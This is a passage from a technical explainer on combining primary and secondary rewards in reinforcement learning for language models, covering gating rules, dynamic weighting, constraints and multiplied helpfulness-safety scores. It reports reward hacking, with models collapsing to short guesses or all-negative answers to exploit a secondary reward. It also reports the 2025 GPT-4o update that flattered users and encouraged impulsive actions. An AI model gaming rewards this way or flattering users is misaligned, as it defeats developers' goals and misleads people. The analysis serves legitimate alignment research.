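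Li and colleagues calculated how much this matters when no answer can earn both rewards. If the hard strategy succeeds at most 45% of the time and the language model starts out favouring the easy one, the model ends up using the easy strategy even when its reward has a thousandth of the other's weight. A set of training problems usually includes some that the model rarely solves, so no small weight is safe for all of them.

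### Crediting secondary rewards only for correct answers

Li and colleagues propose paying for a secondary reward only when an answer also earns the primary one. Their rule, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), sets the training reward to

R = P × (1 + λS) / (1 + λ)

P is the primary reward, S is the secondary one, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Their experiments use λ = 1, so a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a correct, short one earns 1. They prove that the hard strategy now wins from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

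TAG can also choose the primary reward. It trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the model's behaviour least, on the theory that rewards with shortcuts make a model behave strangely. This test picked correctness in every experiment. But a reward that the model almost never earned would also change its behaviour very little, so a developer who knows her main goal should choose the primary reward herself.

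In one set of experiments, a correct answer earned the primary reward and an answer under 200 tokens earned the secondary one. In another, any negative final answer earned the secondary reward, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four answers is correct, for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

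| Training reward | Brevity, 4B | Average tokens | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Equal weights, normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
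| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the larger model learned to guess in about nine tokens under every rule except TAG. Separate normalisation, the main idea behind GDPO, didn't prevent this collapse. TAG reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the equal sum. It scored about five points lower than training on correctness alone, but its answers were 44% shorter.

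The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the 4-billion-parameter model with the reward for negative answers, but failed for the smaller model on the same task. Li and colleagues tried several weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the smaller model, but lower weights only delayed the point at which nearly all its answers became negative. A developer can't assume that weights tuned on a small model to save money will suit a larger one, or vice versa.

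These tests were severe. The length limit was well below the 310 tokens that the larger model averaged when trained on correctness alone, and a bonus for negative answers is not a reward anyone would want in practice. The brevity results are better evidence about accurate rewards, and the results on a programming task were similar. When the secondary reward was for fast code, adding the rewards with equal weights lowered the larger model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, while TAG scored 0.595.

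Liu and colleagues had already tried almost the same rule with a looser length limit. They gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a wrong answer earned 0, a correct one earned 1, and a correct and short one earned 2. These rewards are twice TAG's with λ = 1. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, the rule raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training. The share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Accuracy on four other benchmarks changed by less than two points.

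Giving the length reward only to correct answers also made the reward weights more useful. Each cut to the length reward's weight then made the model exceed the length limit more often, as a developer would expect. When every short answer earned the reward, cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 had almost no effect.

TAG puts one objective ahead of the other, much as a lexicographic order does, so it suits only some goals. It suits a mathematics model because users rarely want a short wrong answer. It may not suit the delivery robot, because the company may well accept a few close passes in return for punctual parcels. If the robot earns credit for punctuality only on careful trips, with λ = 1, policy A scores 0, B scores between 2 and 4, and C scores 5, so the robot drives slowly and delivers everything late. B could score highest only if λ were above 1.5 and enough of its careful trips were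 also punctual.

### Weights that change during training

AMRP is one of several methods that adjust the weights during training. He and colleagues make each weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. They argue that GDPO amplifies noise from goals the model has already mastered. In their example, normalisation turns random variations of 0.05 in the reward for a mastered goal into scores of about 1.41, nearly as large as the scores for real differences in another reward. Their method improved tool calling by at most about one percentage point.

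In their experiment, the model learned correctness before format, so their method moved weight towards format. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model learned format first, and the weight moved towards accuracy. Both methods adjust the weights according to how quickly the model learns each objective, which does not necessarily match how much people care about it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a reward's weight as it approaches its maximum:

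new weight = w × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the average reward as a fraction of its range, and γ controls how sharply the weight falls as s rises. With equal starting weights and γ = 1, a format reward at 95% of its maximum gets a weight of 0.05, and a correctness reward at 40% gets 0.6. On four mathematics benchmarks, a model trained this way with γ = 0.75 averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for GDPO and 47.4% for He and colleagues' method. The lead over He and colleagues' method is about the size of the variation between training runs. GDPO's answers were much shorter, at 487 tokens instead of 856.

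Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of an inaccurate reward by setting about 30% of the length rewards to 0, whatever the length of the answer. The correctness reward remained exact, yet correctness fell by 5.9 points under GDPO and by 10.2 points under a method that uses the variance of each reward. Training with intact rewards had improved correctness by only 10 to 12 points, so the variance-based method lost nearly all its benefit. Wang and colleagues' own method lost 2.1 to 2.7 points. Corrupting 10% of the rewards made almost no difference. Each figure comes from a single run, but the larger losses show that errors in one reward can damage another objective.

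Faulty rewards can also mislead the weighting. Setting some length rewards to 0 lowers their average, which looks like room for improvement, and makes them vary more, which looks like useful information. A method that bases weights on either statistic may therefore give the faulty reward more weight. Yuan and colleagues likewise warn that AMRP doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the total reward whenever training finds a new point on the Pareto front. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and answers became shorter. With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly. But the multiplier is the same for every answer in a group, so GRPO's division by the standard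 deviation should cancel it. Unless the paper's version of GRPO omits that step, these differences are probably due to chance.

### Constraints with a chosen target

A constraint also changes the weights during training, but it does so to meet a chosen target, such as the limit on harm in Safe RLHF. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) describes a general version in which the developer maximises some rewards and sets a minimum for each of the others.

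Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints for another purpose, to stop training from raising a reward past the level where it is useful. They trained a dialogue model on a combination of learned rewards, each of which was a useful guide only up to a certain level, which depended partly on how strongly the rewards were correlated. Their method adjusts the weights to hold each reward near that level. This addresses a kind of inaccuracy that the other dynamic weights don't, but the developer needs a better measure of quality to find the right levels.

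Constrained training can be unstable because the policy and the weights keep reacting to each other. Li, Ju and Shroff give a simple mathematical example in which each update moves both further from the solution, although their average over time may still be good. A good average is of little use to developers, who release the final model, not an average of all the earlier ones. Li, Ju and Shroff propose an algorithm that predicts the next change before making each update. In an idealised setting, its final policy provably approaches the best one, and for a neural network it comes within a margin that depends on estimation errors and the network's limitations.

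The constraint in the table of TAG results was adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues' method, and it collapsed just as the equal sum did. This is a reason not to rely on constraints when a reward has an easy shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about the original method, which Moskovitz and colleagues designed for learned rewards that become less reliable as they rise.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

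A change in the mix of rewards also caused trouble in ChatGPT, which millions of people use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

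The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

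As in the experiments, an additional reward reduced the influence of the main one. But the new reward was also a poor proxy, since people may approve of flattery that does them no good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or test each change separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings and how much from the way OpenAI combined the rewards. Keeping the rewards separate would have helped only if one of them had measured sycophancy.

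### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI combined two rewards differently in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes a method it used to train GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The newer method scores the answer itself for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

r = h × s

The table compares this with a sum for three invented answers to a risky question.

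| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe general information | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The sum and the product both rank the safe information first, but the sum gives the dangerous instructions nearly as much reward as a refusal, while the product gives them none. The product is Nash welfare without the root, applied to each answer separately. It treats the two scores alike, but Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it because an answer that scores 0 on one objective gets no reward for its score on the other.

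Their experiments still suggest a limit to multiplying rewards. When both rewards are 0 or 1, their product equals the lower of the two, and training on the lower one led the model to give nine-token guesses, because a long correct answer received no reward while a short guess was occasionally right. OpenAI's scores can take intermediate values, and a refusal can score some helpfulness if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative. Most requests therefore have at least one answer that scores reasonably well on both.

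OpenAI reported that the method made models more helpful, improved safety on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and made the remaining failures less severe. It compared the method with refusal-based training, which differs in more than the reward formula, so multiplying the scores may explain only part of the gain. The method also depends on both scores being accurate. If the safety model gave the dangerous instructions 0.9 instead of 0, their reward would rise from 0 to 0.9, and training would push the model toward them rather than the safe information.
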